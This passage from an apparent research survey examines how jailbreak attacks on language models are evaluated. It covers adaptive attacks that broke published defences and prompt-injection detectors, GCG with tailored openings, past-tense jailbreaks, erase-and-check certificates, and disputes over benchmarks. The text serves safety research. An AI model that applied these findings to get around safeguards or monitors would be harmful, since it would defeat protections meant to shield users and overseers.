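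The main objection to testing an altered model is that people won't use that version. This objection doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because attackers can make the same alterations. For a chatbot behind a company's interface, tampering falls outside the threat model, and its success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on $W$. For this reason, Schwinn and colleagues consider such attacks mainly a development tool. Che and colleagues compare them to testing a building under more weight than it will ever carry, though they acknowledge that tampering and prompts may work through different mechanisms. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning, unlike extra weight, changes the thing being tested.

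Tampering is still useful because if fine-tuning recovers a dangerous ability in a few steps, the failure of a prompt attack is weak evidence that no prompt can elicit it. Tamper Attack Resistance held up best in the table, but its low figure is less reassuring because those models often struggled to write fluent text, and some of their resistance may be damage. A gap between tampering and prompt results also doesn't show whether the prompt attack had a bad objective or a weak search.

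### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences by retesting each with the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. Against two defences that rely on carefully worded instructions, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The most resistant of four detectors that screen text for attacks let 71% of them through.

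The attack on circuit breakers succeeded on every HarmBench request tested. Geisler and colleagues' judge-based version of GCG had succeeded on at most 48% of all requests against a model with this defence. The two studies may have given the attacker different amounts of freedom, but the gap in success rates suggests that a much better objective can still leave an estimate far too low.

These retests can't show how much the objective mattered, because the search, the computing power and the attacker's knowledge changed too. One result isolates the effect of the attacker's knowledge. Against MELON, which protects agents from instructions hidden in the data they read, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with full information.

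Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected subset of cases, the participants collectively broke every case, while the automated search broke 69%. Pooling hundreds of people's attempts has the same advantage as combining many attacks. Still, every case that people broke and the search didn't proves that the automated estimate was too low.

Such a case can also show why the search missed the failure. The evaluator computes the attack objective for the successful human prompt and for the best prompt that the search found. If the human prompt scores higher, the search failed to find a higher-scoring prompt that existed. If it scores lower, the objective ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one, so a better search would not have helped. In the four-prompt example, the target opening has a probability of 1% for D and 60% for A, so an evaluator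 who learned of D from a person could conclude that the objective was at fault. This test requires access to the model's probabilities and can diagnose only failures that somebody has found.

An evaluation described as "adaptive" can still miss failures. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of image defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined. Developers had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without considering how their own differed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

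Schwinn and colleagues predicted in early 2025 that independent researchers would rarely retest defences for language models, because the models are expensive to run and current attacks are inefficient. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences later that year, but their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most defences will not get that much attention.

### What would a certificate prove?

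The gap between an attack's result and a certified upper bound is the most the attack can have missed. If an attack breaks 20% of requests and a certificate proves that no allowed attack can break more than 30%, the objective and the search together missed failures on at most 10% of requests.

Nobody can get such a bound by checking every prompt. Che and colleagues point out that there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Exact verification doesn't scale to large models either.

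Guarantees are possible for narrower threat models. Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens after a harmful request. A method called erase-and-check runs a filter on the message as received, then with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises the request on its own, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can hide it. The guarantee is exact, but it doesn't cover a request in different words, a request the filter never recognised, or the behaviour of the language model behind the filter. The extra checks also add false alarms. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless texts, 21 independent checks would block 19% of harmless messages, though the real figure would be lower because the versions are so similar.

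Another kind of guarantee, such as Scholten and colleagues' confidence bounds on leaks, covers the randomness of a model's answers to one fixed prompt. These bounds can be fairly tight and need no assumptions about the model, but they don't apply to any other prompt.

Carlini and colleagues note that proofs about image classifiers usually cover a particular set of test pictures, while users care about pictures outside that set. Likewise, a certificate for a language model on 100 benchmark requests would not cover the other requests users make.

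### Should evaluators choose simpler goals?

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to choose goals that are easier to measure. A benchmark might test only whether a model can be made to use slurs, which a program can detect, instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in one score. Researchers could also compare attacks without a judge, by how far each one improves a fixed objective. Schwinn and colleagues also propose public leaderboards, open models, and versions of commercial models that stay unchanged for a guaranteed period.

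An attack's main weakness can be its objective rather than its search algorithm. Tailored openings raised GCG's success on Llama 3 from 14% to 80% with the same search. The proposal assumes that today's attacks are weak mainly because of their search algorithms, and much of the evidence from exact-string targets supports this, since GCG did far better than AutoPrompt on the same targets. But a leaderboard for the probability of "Sure, here is" would rank attacks by how well they optimise a target that often leads to useless answers.

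Schwinn and colleagues discuss the broader counter-argument that simple objectives can miss the harm that matters. Image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes sometimes failed when the colours or weather in a picture changed. With language models, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense jailbroke most leading systems, a weakness automated attacks had not revealed. Real attackers also face whole systems, with filters and monitoring around the model. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that testing these defences is more like ordinary computer security, where experts tailor attacks to each system, than like research on image classifiers.

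Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic, and claim in the full title of *Position* that work on attacks and defences for language models "is not making any progress". They argue that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that letting a judge define it is circular. For example, a defence whose filter resembles the judge can get a near-perfect score, because the filter blocks the answers that the judge would have flagged. Human readers don't fully solve this, since most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test. Newer models seem harder to attack, but Rando and colleagues think this mostly reflects fewer ordinary failures, with little improvement in the worst case.

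*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) aims for a complete, reproducible evaluation procedure, because choices other than the attacks themselves could have affected earlier results. Its developers had already introduced fixed rules for classifying attacks and a method for choosing which ones to include. These measures should make differences between models easier to interpret, but a reproducible procedure can still miss the same failures every time.

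In practice, Rando and colleagues agree with much of what Schwinn and colleagues propose. They recommend narrow, formal problems for research that aims at scientific understanding, and accept loosely defined ones for research that demonstrates an immediate danger. They ask researchers to say which kind they are doing. A model that never produced a slur under attack would be a real advance in robustness, but we still wouldn't know whether an attack could make it explain how to build a weapon.
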